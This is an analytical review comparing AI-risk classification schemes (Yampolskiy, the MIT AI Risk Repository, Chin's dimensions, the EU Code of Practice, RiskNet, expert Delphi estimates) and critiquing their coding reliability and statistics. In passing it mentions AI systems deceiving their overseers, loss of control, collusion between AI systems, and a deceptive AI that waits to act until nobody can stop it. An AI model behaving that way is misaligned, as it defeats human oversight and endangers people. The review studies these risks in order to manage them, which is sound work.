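*Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) sorts dangerous AI systems by when and how they became dangerous. The timing is either before or after deployment. The cause is a deliberate act, a mistake, the system's surroundings, or changes the system makes to itself. Yampolskiy gives examples for all eight combinations. A saboteur might deliberately corrupt a system's training data before deployment, or a hacker might reverse a deployed system's goal so that it tries to maximize cancer cases instead of curing cancer. Examples involving the surroundings include people extracting a complete AI system from an alien radio signal, and a cosmic ray flipping the one bit that keeps a deployed system friendly.

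Yampolskiy says most of these problems could go in several cells, and that he put each one where it seemed most likely to occur. Some of the overlap comes from the cause axis, which combines whether anyone intended the harm with whether its cause was inside the system. If somebody designs a system to rewrite itself into a weapon, the danger is both deliberate and internal. Yampolskiy considers deliberately malevolent AI the most dangerous kind because its designer can build in every other kind of fault, which is a good reason to record intent separately from the fault.

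Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, also use two axes but divide them much more finely. One axis is the AI's level, which runs from narrow systems that are good at particular tasks, through "young" AI that is slightly above human level and starting to improve itself, to "mature" AI that has taken over the world. The other is agency, or whose decisions lead to the catastrophe: people's, the AI's, those of several interacting agents, or nobody's. The AI's level roughly indicates how long people have to prepare, and agency indicates whether to direct prevention at scientists, states, society as a whole or the AI itself.

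The full table has eight levels and ten kinds of agency, and about two thirds of its 80 cells are empty. Turchin and Denkenberger say the classification helped them identify risks that other researchers usually overlook. These include a computer virus with narrow AI that adapts itself to many kinds of hardware, and a mature AI that governs the world and then halts because of a technical or philosophical problem.

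Turchin and Denkenberger also assume that most accidents have one main contributor and that most prevention should focus on it, but their own example counts against this. They list the 2018 Uber crash under human error because the safety driver was not watching the road, but later say the car clearly needed to get better at recognizing pedestrians. Zwetsloot and Dafoe add that engineers had switched off the emergency brake. Naming a single main contributor would leave out at least one of these faults, and each has its own remedy.

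### How the MIT repository collects and codes risks

The MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database, applies profiles to a much larger collection of risks. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) describe the March 2026 version in *The AI Risk Repository*. It contains 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. They built it partly because researchers use the same word for different problems. "Privacy" can mean protection from a model leaking sensitive training data or from government surveillance. The profiles of these two risks differ because an AI system usually leaks data unintentionally, while people carry out surveillance on purpose.

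A database search in April 2024, citation searches and expert suggestions produced 17,288 records. Two reviewers screened them using software that learned from their decisions and moved likely candidates to the top of the list. They stopped after 50 records in a row were irrelevant, having screened 7,945 and left the other 9,343 unread. In one known failure, the software ranked one of four papers the reviewers already knew to be important several thousand places further down the list. When they switched to another model, that paper ranked in the top two.

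The team read 91 documents in full and kept 43, including nine that experts had suggested. They then assessed 122 recommendations made by December 2025 and added 31. In total, 40 of the 74 frameworks came from recommendations, so the collection depends partly on which experts the team consulted and who chose to send suggestions.

To build their attributes, Slattery and colleagues started with Yampolskiy's grid and tried to code a sample of risks with it. Where risks did not fit, they revised the categories and tried again, three times in all. The result replaces his cause axis with two attributes, entity and intent, and adds an "other" answer to every attribute. The table gives the definitions and the share of coded risks with each answer:

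| Attribute | Answer | Meaning | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human | A person's decision or action causes the risk | 38% |
| | AI | An AI system's decision or action causes it | 42% |
| | Other | People and AI cause it together, or the cause is unclear | 20% |
| Intent | Intentional | The risk is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal | 35% |
| | Unintentional | The risk is an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal | 35% |
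| | Other | The intent is unclear | 30% |
| Timing | Pre-deployment | The risk occurs before deployment | 13% |
| | Post-deployment | The risk occurs after training and deployment | 62% |
| | Other | The risk occurs in both periods, or the time is unclear | 25% |

Coders followed each source's description and tried not to infer anything it left out. The repository therefore records how people have described AI risks, which may differ from how the risks would arise. One reviewer coded each risk and discussed it with the team where necessary. Nobody has yet formally tested whether independent users would code the risks the same way.

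### The coded risks and the "other" answers

Slattery and colleagues could code 1,480 of the 1,725 risks, or 86 per cent. Another 136 lacked enough information, and the team discarded 87 that did not meet its definition of a risk. One framework, for example, listed "Governance - Regulation" without explaining how regulation was a risk. These figures add up to 1,703, so 22 risks are unaccounted for.

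The "other" answers reduce the useful information further. Slattery and colleagues give the share with "other" as the entity as 21 per cent in their introduction and 20 per cent in their detailed results. They say this answer covers both ambiguous cases and risks that arise from interaction between people and AI. If a doctor trusts a faulty diagnosis because the program sounded confident, the classifier knows that both contributed. But a warning about insecure software tools may not specify who would exploit them, which leaves the entity unknown. Separate "both" and "unknown" answers would show how many risks involve interaction. The timing attribute has the same problem.

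Adding up the published combinations suggests that only about half of the coded risks, and roughly 42 per cent of all 1,725, have a definite answer on all three attributes.

The most common combination, at 18 per cent, is a person who causes harm intentionally after deployment (a malicious user). The next, at 14 per cent, is an AI system that causes harm unintentionally after deployment (a malfunctioning machine). Entity and intent are coded separately but are clearly correlated, and both combinations occur more often than they would if the two attributes were unrelated. Without a correlation, about 13 per cent of the coded risks would be intentional human acts (0.38 × 0.35 = 0.133), but the actual figure is about 23 per cent across all three answers on timing.

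People cause harm unintentionally in about 9 per cent of coded risks, for example by choosing poor training data. AI systems cause it intentionally in at least 8 per cent, for example by deceiving the people who oversee them. These less familiar combinations matter because calling the first kind an AI malfunction, or the second an accident, would direct attention to the wrong remedy.

The definition of intent is also weak because it counts an outcome as "intentional" if it was expected, whether or not anybody wanted it. A company that knowingly accepts a danger for profit is therefore coded the same way as a terrorist. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues separate these cases, as does the accountability tree.

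### Timing and the limits of counting

Slattery and colleagues found nearly five times as many post-deployment risks as pre-deployment ones, and warn that too much attention to deployed systems could hide dangers from development. They say the right balance depends on how frequent and severe the risks are, which the repository does not record.

Some of the imbalance may come from how people describe risks. Suppose a bank's program learns from biased records before deployment and unfairly rejects loan applicants afterwards. Slattery and colleagues count vulnerabilities from programming errors as pre-deployment, but a coder would probably choose post-deployment if a framework described the rejected applicants. Coding the time of the cause and the time of the harm separately would solve this.

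Yampolskiy did not define deployment, so Slattery and colleagues took it to mean the point when end users, and not only developers, use a product. Companies now blur this boundary by releasing models, monitoring them, retraining them and releasing them again. A model can also harm outsiders before it has any end users, as happened in the breaches during Anthropic's tests.

The percentages measure how often risks appear in the literature, so a minor risk that many documents mention can have a higher percentage than a catastrophic risk that few mention. Three of the 74 documents are closely related papers by Weidinger and colleagues, so a risk that appears in all three can count three times.

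For this reason, one use that Slattery and colleagues suggest is doubtful. They propose that regulators could address risks attributed to people through training requirements and risks attributed to AI systems through technical standards. Both measures may be sensible, but regulators can't use the share of risks attributed to each cause to decide how much to spend on each measure. An AI system's harmful action may also result from a developer's choices. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge this when they say that many "AI risks" require people to act during design, development or governance.

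### Domains and neglected risks

The three attributes describe how a risk arises. A separate domain taxonomy describes the harm, and Slattery and colleagues could code 1,506 risks with it, or 87 per cent. It has seven domains:

- discrimination and toxicity
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious actors and misuse
- human-computer interaction
- socioeconomic and environmental harm
- AI system safety, failures and limitations

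These contain 24 narrower subdomains. The domains overlap, but each risk goes only in the most relevant one.

In practice, the domains mix harms with causes. False information belongs under misinformation if an AI system produces it inadvertently, but under malicious actors if somebody spreads it to influence an election. These cases differ in intent, which the database already records. Someone searching for all the risks of false information therefore has to look in at least two domains. Competition between developers is a subdomain of socioeconomic harm, although it is mainly a cause of other harms.

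The taxonomy is useful for finding gaps in the frameworks. On average a framework covers eight of the 24 subdomains, and none covers more than 20. More than three quarters of the frameworks discuss AI system safety, and a similar share discuss socioeconomic and environmental harm. Only 7 per cent include risks from several interacting AI systems, and only 3 per cent (two documents) include the welfare and rights of AI systems that might be sentient.

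A company that used one typical framework as its checklist would therefore miss many known risks. Slattery and colleagues recommend using the 24 subdomains in design reviews instead. The gap in coverage of multi-agent risks is especially relevant to companies that sell AI agents, because Hammond and colleagues' driving experiment showed that systems that work on their own can fail when they interact.

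However, a subject with a low percentage may still be studied elsewhere. Slattery and colleagues excluded documents that dealt with only one category of risk, so a paper devoted to AI welfare would not normally have qualified. They also assigned each risk to only one domain, which could hide some multi-agent risks. For example, a coder might reasonably put price-fixing by algorithms under economic harm. Every entry comes from an existing framework, so the database cannot include a risk that no framework has mentioned.

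In *ASTRA*, Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues (2026) regard the repository's combination of causes and domains as a strong template for the database of AI risks they are building for India, but they say the repository relies largely on Western settings and commercial systems. Western taxonomies omit caste discrimination, for instance. Many Indians write only their initials to hide their caste, so a rule that protects names may not protect what they most want to conceal. A welfare program that overlooks eligible families can also do serious harm without producing a harmful output.

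The repository's selection rules partly support this criticism, since they exclude non-English documents and frameworks about a single location. But "Western" is not entirely accurate, because several of the most cited documents come from Chinese universities. A coder in Delhi can apply the entity, intent and timing attributes as easily as one in Boston, and only the list of domains needs local additions.

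### Chin's seven dimensions

The repository describes risks but does not assign remedies to them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, a 2025 paper by Ze Shen Chin of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, tries to connect the two. Chin asks seven questions about each catastrophic risk and links most of the answers to risk-management measures:

| Dimension | Possible answers | Examples of measures |
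|---|---|---|
| Intent | Intentional; unintentional | Intentional: identity checks on customers, stronger security. Unintentional: accountability mechanisms, analysis of past failures |
| Competency | Competent (AI succeeds at something harmful); incompetent (AI fails at something people want) | Competent: tests of dangerous capabilities. Incompetent: work on trustworthy AI |
| Entity | Humans; AI; a combination | Humans: capability tests. AI: systems that do not act as agents, better monitoring of those that do. Combination: frameworks for collaboration |
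| Polarity | Single-agent; multi-agent | Multi-agent: maps of how agents interact, threat modelling for groups of agents |
| Linearity | Linear; non-linear (with feedback loops or cascades) | Linear: traditional risk management. Non-linear: analysis of the whole system |
| Reach | Internalized (harm mainly to those directly involved); externalized (harm to others) | Externalized: impact assessments, better-designed incentives |
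| Order | First-order; second-order (a consequence of an earlier effect) | Second-order: evaluation of AI in real-world use |

Single-agent, internalized and first-order risks get no extra measures, because Chin considers those for the other dimensions sufficient.

Chin then applies the dimensions to six risks. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and "variable" marks a dimension that is not specifically relevant to the risk:

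| Risk | Intent | Competency | Entity | Polarity | Linearity | Reach | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Intentional | Competent | Humans | Single-agent | Linear | Internalized | First |
| Cyber offence | Intentional | Competent | Variable | Single-agent | Linear | Internalized | First |
| Sudden loss of control | Variable | Competent | AI | Single-agent | Linear | Internalized | First |
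| Gradual loss of control | Unintentional | Competent | Variable | Multi-agent | Non-linear | Internalized | First |
| Environmental risk | Unintentional | Variable | Variable | Variable | Linear | Externalized | First |
| Geopolitical risk | Unintentional | Variable | Variable | Variable | Non-linear | Externalized | Second |

To use the scheme, a planner reads along a row and collects the measures for each answer. For a biological weapon, these include identity checks, protecting the model from theft, testing what it can do, and traditional risk management. For gradual loss of control, the planner would study past failures, map how AI agents interact, and analyse the whole economy as a system. The rows therefore lead to clearly different plans, which a list of catastrophes would not.

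### What the 192 cells contain

Six dimensions have two possible answers and one has three, so there are 2⁶ × 3 = 192 cells, or combinations of answers. Chin illustrates six profiles. If "variable" means that any answer is possible, a profile can cover several cells. Environmental risk, for example, covers 2 × 3 × 2 = 12. Together, the six profiles cover 31 different cells, leaving 161 without an example.

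None of the six risks depends on an AI system being incompetent. Competency is either "competent" or "variable" in every row, so none of the risks matches Shah and colleagues' example of an AI agent that overloads a power line. Chin chose commonly discussed risks and does not claim the list is exhaustive, but a planner who looked only at these six would underestimate the importance of ordinary failures.

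Different risks can also have the same profile. A cyberattack carried out by people is coded the same way as a CBRN attack, although the remedies differ, with software patches used against cyberattacks and vaccines against biological ones. The seven dimensions do not distinguish these cases because none of them records what the attack damages. The repository's domains do not separate them either, because cyberattacks and weapons share a subdomain. Avin and colleagues' classification by critical system would separate them.

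Chin addresses this with a second method, risk pathway modelling, which traces a scenario step by step from hazard to harm. In the biological example, a company develops and releases an AI tool for designing biological agents, and somebody uses it to design, produce and release one. Intervention is possible at each step, from limiting the tool's abilities to reducing the severity of the pandemic. Chin presents the two methods as complementary, with the dimensions suggesting general measures and the pathway suggesting specific ones.

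A further limitation is that Chin assigns a list of measures to each answer separately, whatever the other answers are. The 192 cells therefore contain no more advice than the lists for the 15 answers. This keeps the scheme manageable, but some measures make sense only for certain combinations of answers. For example, Chin allows that a sudden loss of control could be intentional. A planner would then look up the measures for intentional harm and find identity checks on customers. Those might stop a person who wants to release a dangerous AI system, but they are useless if the intention is the system's own.

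### Testing the profiles

The paper codes gradual loss of control inconsistently. The summary table lists it as "competent" and "first-order", but the detailed discussion codes both attributes as "variable". This matters because "variable" would also make measures for unreliable AI and second-order effects relevant.

Chin's explanation of second-order effects supports the detailed discussion. He gives political instability after mass unemployment as an example. In his pathway for gradual loss of control, AI replaces human workers, so people can no longer afford basic necessities and lose their autonomy. That loss also results from unemployment, so "first-order" seems wrong for at least part of the risk.

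Chin's answers on reach are harder to defend. He calls a risk internalized if the harm falls mainly on those directly involved in the activity, and externalized if it extends to others. He classes CBRN weapons as internalized, although an epidemic would mostly kill people who had nothing to do with the attack. He also classes sudden loss of control as internalized, even though he lists human extinction as its consequence.

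Victims whom an attacker chose might count as directly involved, such as somebody who receives a letter containing anthrax, as in the 2001 attacks that Chin uses as a precedent. People infected later by a contagious disease would not count on that basis, nor would the billions who would die in an extinction. Chin may mean "externalized" to cover only side effects of ordinary business, such as emissions from data centres. If so, the definition should include that limit, because a planner who follows it as written would add impact assessments to the plan for weapons, contrary to the table.

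The historical example for gradual loss of control does not match its profile either. Chin uses the flash crash of 2010 because trading firms had introduced algorithms over several years before the market collapsed within minutes. The crash was unintentional, multi-agent and non-linear, as in the profile. But it differs on two of the seven dimensions, because the algorithms were hardly competent and the losses spread to investors who had not used them.

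Chin acknowledges that the choice of dimensions is subjective and may omit useful ones. Profiles with more dimensions are also more likely to contain an error. A classifier who gets each answer right 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, will get all three of the repository's attributes right 73 per cent of the time (0.9³), but all seven of Chin's dimensions only 48 per cent of the time (0.9⁷). Anyone counting complete profiles would therefore get many of them wrong, though a planner can still use the correct answers in a partly wrong profile.

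### Type, nature and source in the European code

AI companies can comply with European Union law partly by using codes of practice that describe risks in a related way. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the EU's AI Act provides for these codes to identify the type and nature of systemic risks and, where appropriate, their sources. The Act, as quoted by Uuk and colleagues, defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models, significantly affects the EU market and can spread at scale.

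Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, wrote the chapter on safety and security, dated 10 July 2025. Its first appendix describes systemic risks in three ways:

- Type is what could suffer: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or society as a whole.
- Nature is how the risk behaves. The attributes include a significant impact, high speed, effects that compound or cascade, difficulty of reversal, and asymmetric impact, which means large harm from a few people or events.
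- Source is what gives rise to the risk, including capabilities such as offensive hacking. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the sources also include adaptive learning, failures of coordination and collusion with other AI systems.

The attributes describing a risk's nature record how severe it is and how it develops, which the repository does not. A released pathogen and a gradual loss of human influence could both be impossible to reverse, but people would have only a few days to react to the pathogen. The code also covers collusion between AI systems, although few of the repository's frameworks include multi-agent risks.

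The code's five types of risk overlap, and a risk can have several attributes and sources, so risks do not fit into the separate cells of a grid. A company uses the types, attributes and sources to decide which of its model's risks are systemic, then traces how those risks could cause harm. If a model has strong hacking abilities, for instance, that capability would be the source, the types might be safety and public security, and the attributes would include speed and cascading effects. The company could then test the hacking ability, restrict who may use it and prepare for failures that spread between networks.

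### What providers have to do

The safety chapter applies only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. Companies that sign it commit to a safety and security framework that sets out how they will keep systemic risks at an acceptable level. *Regulating AI Agents* adds that their safety measures must be proportionate to the risks they identify. According to the law firm BCLP, the deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm. A company has two days if its model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, and five days after a serious cybersecurity breach.

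Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act's obligations for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. A company that does not sign must demonstrate compliance another way, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission says signatories who follow the code get less paperwork and more legal certainty. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) dates enforcement by the Commission's AI Office to 2026 for new models and 2027 for existing ones.

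The appendix also names four specific risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) reports considerable tension during drafting over whether to focus on extreme dangers or give equal attention to other risks, such as those to fundamental rights. It criticizes the outcome because the list covers fundamental rights only to a limited extent, under manipulation.

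Concentrating on a few severe dangers is reasonable, because a company cannot test for everything with equal care. But the AI Act's legal definition lists fundamental rights alongside health and safety, so it does not explain the omission. A company could still use the types, attributes and sources to identify large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk. However, it would have to do so on its own initiative, and it has a commercial interest in finding as few systemic risks as possible.

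The legal definition also fits some catastrophes badly. A war that begins because governments are competing over AI is hardly specific to the capabilities of one company's model, and Chin says the measures against it have more to do with diplomacy than with developing AI. Uuk and colleagues found that systemic risks rarely have a single source and tend to accumulate. If 20 companies' models each replaced a small share of workers, each company could truthfully report a modest effect while the total was large. A company's profile of its own model will not contain that total. Signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the code consistently, and it could compare their assessments and add up the effects.

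## How reliably the axes are applied, and what the data show

A profile of a risk is useful to other people only if they would have classified the risk the same way. Slattery and colleagues had not tested whether different people would agree when assigning the repository's entity, intent and timing attributes. In *RiskNet* (2026), Zhang, Ye and colleagues at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications apply these attributes to tens of thousands of real events and report how closely their experts agreed.

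### From news reports to labelled incidents

Zhang and colleagues started with more than 680 million news records. Keyword searches and a language model reduced these to about 777,000 reports of AI risks, of which 264,776 described a specific event. Another program compared reports in pairs and grouped those about the same event into 54,386 clusters. Almost 30 per cent of the clusters contain only one report, and the largest contains 151.

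The number of clusters probably overstates the number of events. The program adds a report to a cluster only if it matches every report already there, because a looser rule had merged more than 260,000 reports into one cluster. The strict rule splits some events instead. In a test with 351 known incidents, it produced 476 clusters. At that rate, the 54,386 clusters would represent about 40,000 events.

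Experts labelled 2,285 of the incidents. For each one, they recorded the three causal attributes, one or more of the repository's domains, and one of four risk levels from the EU's AI Act (unacceptable, high, limited or minimal). A language model first proposed labels based on summaries of five news reports per incident. Two experts then reviewed each incident independently, and a third settled their disagreements. Agreement between the two experts was 0.74 by Cohen's kappa.

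### What a kappa of 0.74 means

Cohen's kappa corrects for the fact that two coders will sometimes agree by chance. If *pₒ* is the share of cases on which they agree, and *pₑ* is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each coder uses each answer, then

κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

Suppose two coders each call half of all incidents intentional. They would agree half the time by chance (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5). If they actually agree on 87 incidents out of 100, kappa is (0.87 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.74. If each coder instead calls 90 per cent of incidents intentional, chance agreement rises to 0.82, and they would have to agree on about 95 incidents out of 100 to reach the same kappa.

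Zhang and colleagues call their result substantial agreement, the usual description of such a value. But they give a single figure for the whole labelling task, so the experts may have agreed almost perfectly on timing and much less on risk level.

The bigger problem is that the experts reviewed labels a model had already proposed, so their agreement of 0.74 is probably higher than it would have been without those labels. For example, suppose there are two equally common answers and experts working from scratch would agree on 70 per cent of incidents, for a kappa of 0.4. If both accept the model's label without much thought in the same half of cases, they agree on all of those and on 70 per cent of the rest. Total agreement rises to 85 per cent and kappa to 0.7, although neither expert judges incidents any better. The model's suggestions may still have been good, and the experts may have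 checked them carefully.

### High accuracy with little information

Zhang and colleagues trained language models on four fifths of the labelled incidents and tested them on the rest. The larger of their two trained models, a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, did best on most of the causal measures. They used the smaller one, with 14 billion parameters, to label the full dataset.

| Axis | Larger model: accuracy | Larger model: F1 | Smaller model: accuracy | Smaller model: F1 |
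|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.34 |
| Entity | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Intent | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Risk level | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

Accuracy is the share of incidents the model labels correctly. The F1 score for each answer is the harmonic mean of precision (how often the model is right when it gives that answer) and recall (how often it gives that answer when that answer is right), so it is low if either is low. Zhang and colleagues do not say how they averaged F1 across answers, but scores so far below the accuracy suggest that they gave rare answers the same weight as common ones.

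An invented example shows why the two measures differ. Of 100 incidents, 93 arose after deployment and 7 before. One program labels every incident "after", while another is designed to identify the early cases but makes some mistakes.

| | Always answers "after" | Tries to find early cases |
|---|---|---|
| "After" cases labelled correctly | 93 of 93 | 89 of 93 |
| "Before" cases labelled correctly | 0 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
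| Accuracy | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| F1 for "after" | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| F1 for "before" | 0 | 0.53 |
| Average F1 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| Cohen's kappa with the correct labels | 0 | 0.50 |

Both programs are 93 per cent accurate, but the first would be useless to anyone looking for problems that began during development.

On timing, the smaller model may have done little better than a program that always answers "after". The model's F1 was 0.34, which is lower than that program could get if there were only two possible answers. Zhang and colleagues describe only two, but there was probably a third, such as the repository's "other". With three, the program would get an average F1 of about 0.32. The timing labels on the full dataset may therefore contain little beyond the most common answer. The larger model's F1 of 0.58 suggests that it did find some of the rarer cases.

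The same problem affects the domain labels. The smaller model's accuracy on subdomains is 0.93, but this counts a separate yes-or-no decision for each of 25 subdomains. If an incident belongs to one subdomain, a program that assigned none would get 24 of the 25 decisions right. The model's F1 is only 0.37 when all subdomains count equally.

For risk level, by contrast, even the accuracy is poor. The AI Act's levels depend largely on what a system is for and how people use it, which a news report may not explain. If the test results hold for the full dataset, about 25,000 of the 54,386 clusters have the wrong risk level. An incident's profile is also more likely to contain an error when it covers more axes. If errors on different axes were independent, the smaller model would get entity, intent and timing all correct for about 59 per cent of incidents, and all four axes, including risk level,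 for about 32 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues recommend using the labels to study large groups of incidents but advise against using them to judge individual ones. Averages can be useful even when many labels are wrong, but only if the mistakes roughly cancel out. Mistakes don't cancel out when a model assigns the most common label too often, because that label then looks more common than it is.

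### Other tests of agreement

Other researchers have tested agreement on much smaller samples. For *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), which presents a taxonomy of AI security incidents, three authors tagged the same five incidents. The paper measures their overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of tags that coders share divided by the number that any of them used. The index averaged 0.71 and ranged from 0.65 to 0.78. ChatGPT's overlap with the human coders was about 0.55. The human coders disagreed most about how to classify harm, which the paper attributes to two of them having much less experience than the third. The Jaccard index does not correct for chance agreement, and five incidents are too few for a firm conclusion.

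Coders have differed in how they classify harms in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) describes work on a harm taxonomy from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Better definitions, examples and procedures reduced the variation between coders but did not eliminate it, partly because coders brought different cultural and personal experiences to the task.

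Some uncertainty comes from the incident reports. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (2022) lets coders mark each label as "known" or "potential". In the first 41 incidents from the database, 51 per cent of the labels were only potential, although the coders were experts in machine learning or AI safety. They also recorded an average of nearly four technical causes per incident. When a news report does not establish the cause of an accident, two coders may disagree about it even though both have made a reasonable guess.

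The database hosts several taxonomies because its founders assumed that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). Nobody has applied any of the taxonomies to the whole database. Sidhu and colleagues think having several is useful because some describe why an incident happened and others describe the harm. They consider it an open question whether incident categories can be exhaustive and mutually exclusive without becoming too broad to be informative.

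Kappa can be misleading in small, lopsided samples. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues used a language model to classify 575,000 Reddit posts about harm from AI. Two researchers then checked samples of its labels. They agreed on 12 of the 14 labels they checked for who had been harmed, or 85.7 per cent, yet kappa was zero. This happens if one researcher accepts all 14 labels and the other accepts 12. The agreement expected by chance is then also 12/14, and kappa measures only agreement beyond chance.

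The zero means that the sample contained too few doubtful labels to show whether the researchers could recognize one, not that they disagreed about everything. Rowe and colleagues also report an AC1 of 0.84 for the same posts. Gwet's AC1 is a measure of agreement that is less affected by lopsided answers. Agreement was lower when the researchers checked which categories of harm the posts belonged to. They agreed in 72 per cent of cases, with a kappa of 0.31 and an AC1 of 0.65. Rowe and colleagues attribute this to ambiguous posts and unclear boundaries between harms. As with the news dataset, the researchers were reviewing a model's answers, so independent coding might have produced less agreement.

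### Why incidents cannot validate categories of catastrophe

Even perfectly labelled incidents would not show how common each kind of harm is. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026) that a count of reported incidents depends on how much people use AI, how often that use causes harm, and how often somebody reports the harm. If use triples while reported incidents double, and the share reported stays the same, harm per use has fallen by a third.

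Mengesha and colleagues propose a two-axis grid that classifies risks by whether exposure is rising and whether harm per exposure is rising. A risk is "escalating" if both are rising and "mitigating" if more people are exposed but each exposure does less harm. They leave a risk unclassified if the evidence is too weak to establish either trend.

They also show how much the measured increase depends on whether one counts database entries or conversations. They looked for American conversations in which chatbots encouraged or failed to discourage suicide or self-harm. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But one entry can describe a single death or a company's estimate covering thousands of users. Counting conversations instead gave 2 for 2024 and between about 10,000 and 110,000 for 2025.

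Databases built from news also overrepresent sudden, dramatic events and underrepresent slow or diffuse harm. Social media has different gaps. Rowe and colleagues built their categories from Reddit posts alone, then compared them with the MIT repository's 24 subdomains. Their categories fully covered 13 subdomains, partly covered eight, and missed power centralization, environmental harm and AI welfare. Reddit users mostly write about their own experiences, and few have experienced power centralization personally.

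Data on ordinary incidents cannot validate categories of catastrophe. Even good agreement between coders on thousands of frauds and software faults would not show that the categories separate the ways in which AI could kill a large part of humanity, because none of those incidents is an example. Labels can also make incidents seem closer to catastrophe than they are. About 18 per cent of Zhang and colleagues' incidents come under "cyberattacks, weapon development or use & mass harm", but an ordinary piece of malware qualifies for that subdomain.

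The absence of a catastrophe from the data also does not establish that one is unlikely. If none of *n* independent cases has some property, a common statistical rule puts the upper limit on its frequency at about 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence. For 54,386 cases that is about 1 in 18,000, so up to three catastrophes could be expected in another 54,000 incidents. Even this weak limit holds only if catastrophes arise in the same way as everyday failures, and a deceptive AI system that waits to act until nobody can stop it would cause few incidents beforehand.

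Incident data can still improve the schemes by revealing unclear definitions and missing categories. Near misses would be more relevant to catastrophes than completed frauds. However, Sidhu and colleagues found that AI, unlike established high-risk industries, has no widely adopted system for collecting them.

### Expert estimates of severity

Researchers have asked experts about these risks because there are no catastrophes to count. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study ran in three rounds from September to November 2025 and was published in June 2026. Of the 272 experts who took part, 214 completed every round. They considered the MIT repository's 24 subdomains, and for most questions each expert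 rated only those in which they claimed expertise. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk.

For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The levels cover ten kinds of harm, including damage to democracy and privacy. The table gives the thresholds for deaths and financial losses:

| Level | Deaths | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None | Under $10,000 |
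| 2. Minor | None, but moderate to severe injuries | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million | At least $100 billion |

The threshold for "catastrophic" here is far lower than Sundaram and Mani's threshold for a global catastrophe, which is at least 800 million deaths. A cyberattack that killed nobody but cost $100 billion would count as "catastrophic". The scale has a gap between $10 billion and $100 billion because Saeri and colleagues raised the top threshold after a pilot test.

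The experts rated each risk under two scenarios. In the first, companies and governments add no further measures specific to AI. In the second, they make practical and cost-effective efforts. These are the five risks with the highest average severity in the first scenario:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm (95% interval) | Chance with mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
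| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | Between 5% and 10% |

The order means little because the averages differ by only 0.05 and all five intervals overlap. The intervals also describe only the uncertainty in the experts' average opinion, which could be wrong.

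The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm if no further measures were taken. With mitigation, five remained above 10 per cent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and power centralization, which are in the table, and environmental harm and inequality, which are not. All 24 stayed above 5 per cent. The chance for competitive dynamics fell by more than half, which suggests that the experts thought practical measures could greatly reduce the risk from racing. However, the study did not specify the measures, so each expert may have imagined a different set. The results show what the experts expect from mitigation in general, not how well any particular policy works.

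The probabilities may also be too high. Saeri and colleagues note that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than experienced forecasters do. The experts judged the risks closest to their own work. When all of them chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, overreliance on AI ranked eighth, though it ranked twentieth by severity.

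The study's harm axis did not fit one of the risks it included, the welfare of AI systems. None of the ten kinds of harm covered harm to an AI system, so experts had to adapt the column on human rights, which they found difficult. Saeri and colleagues left these results out of their main figures and warned that the low ratings do not show that the risk is unimportant.

### Overlapping risks and double counting

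Saeri and colleagues say in a supplement that their list of risks was designed to be mutually exclusive and exhaustive, and that this mattered because experts had to rate clearly distinct risks. Yet they acknowledge in a footnote to the main text that an AI system helping somebody make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

The footnote is right about the overlap, which affects two of the three highest-rated risks. An expert worried about AI-assisted pandemics could reasonably raise the estimate for both, and a reader who then treated them as separate dangers would count the same pandemic twice. Competitive dynamics also overlaps with both risks, because racing can make them worse.

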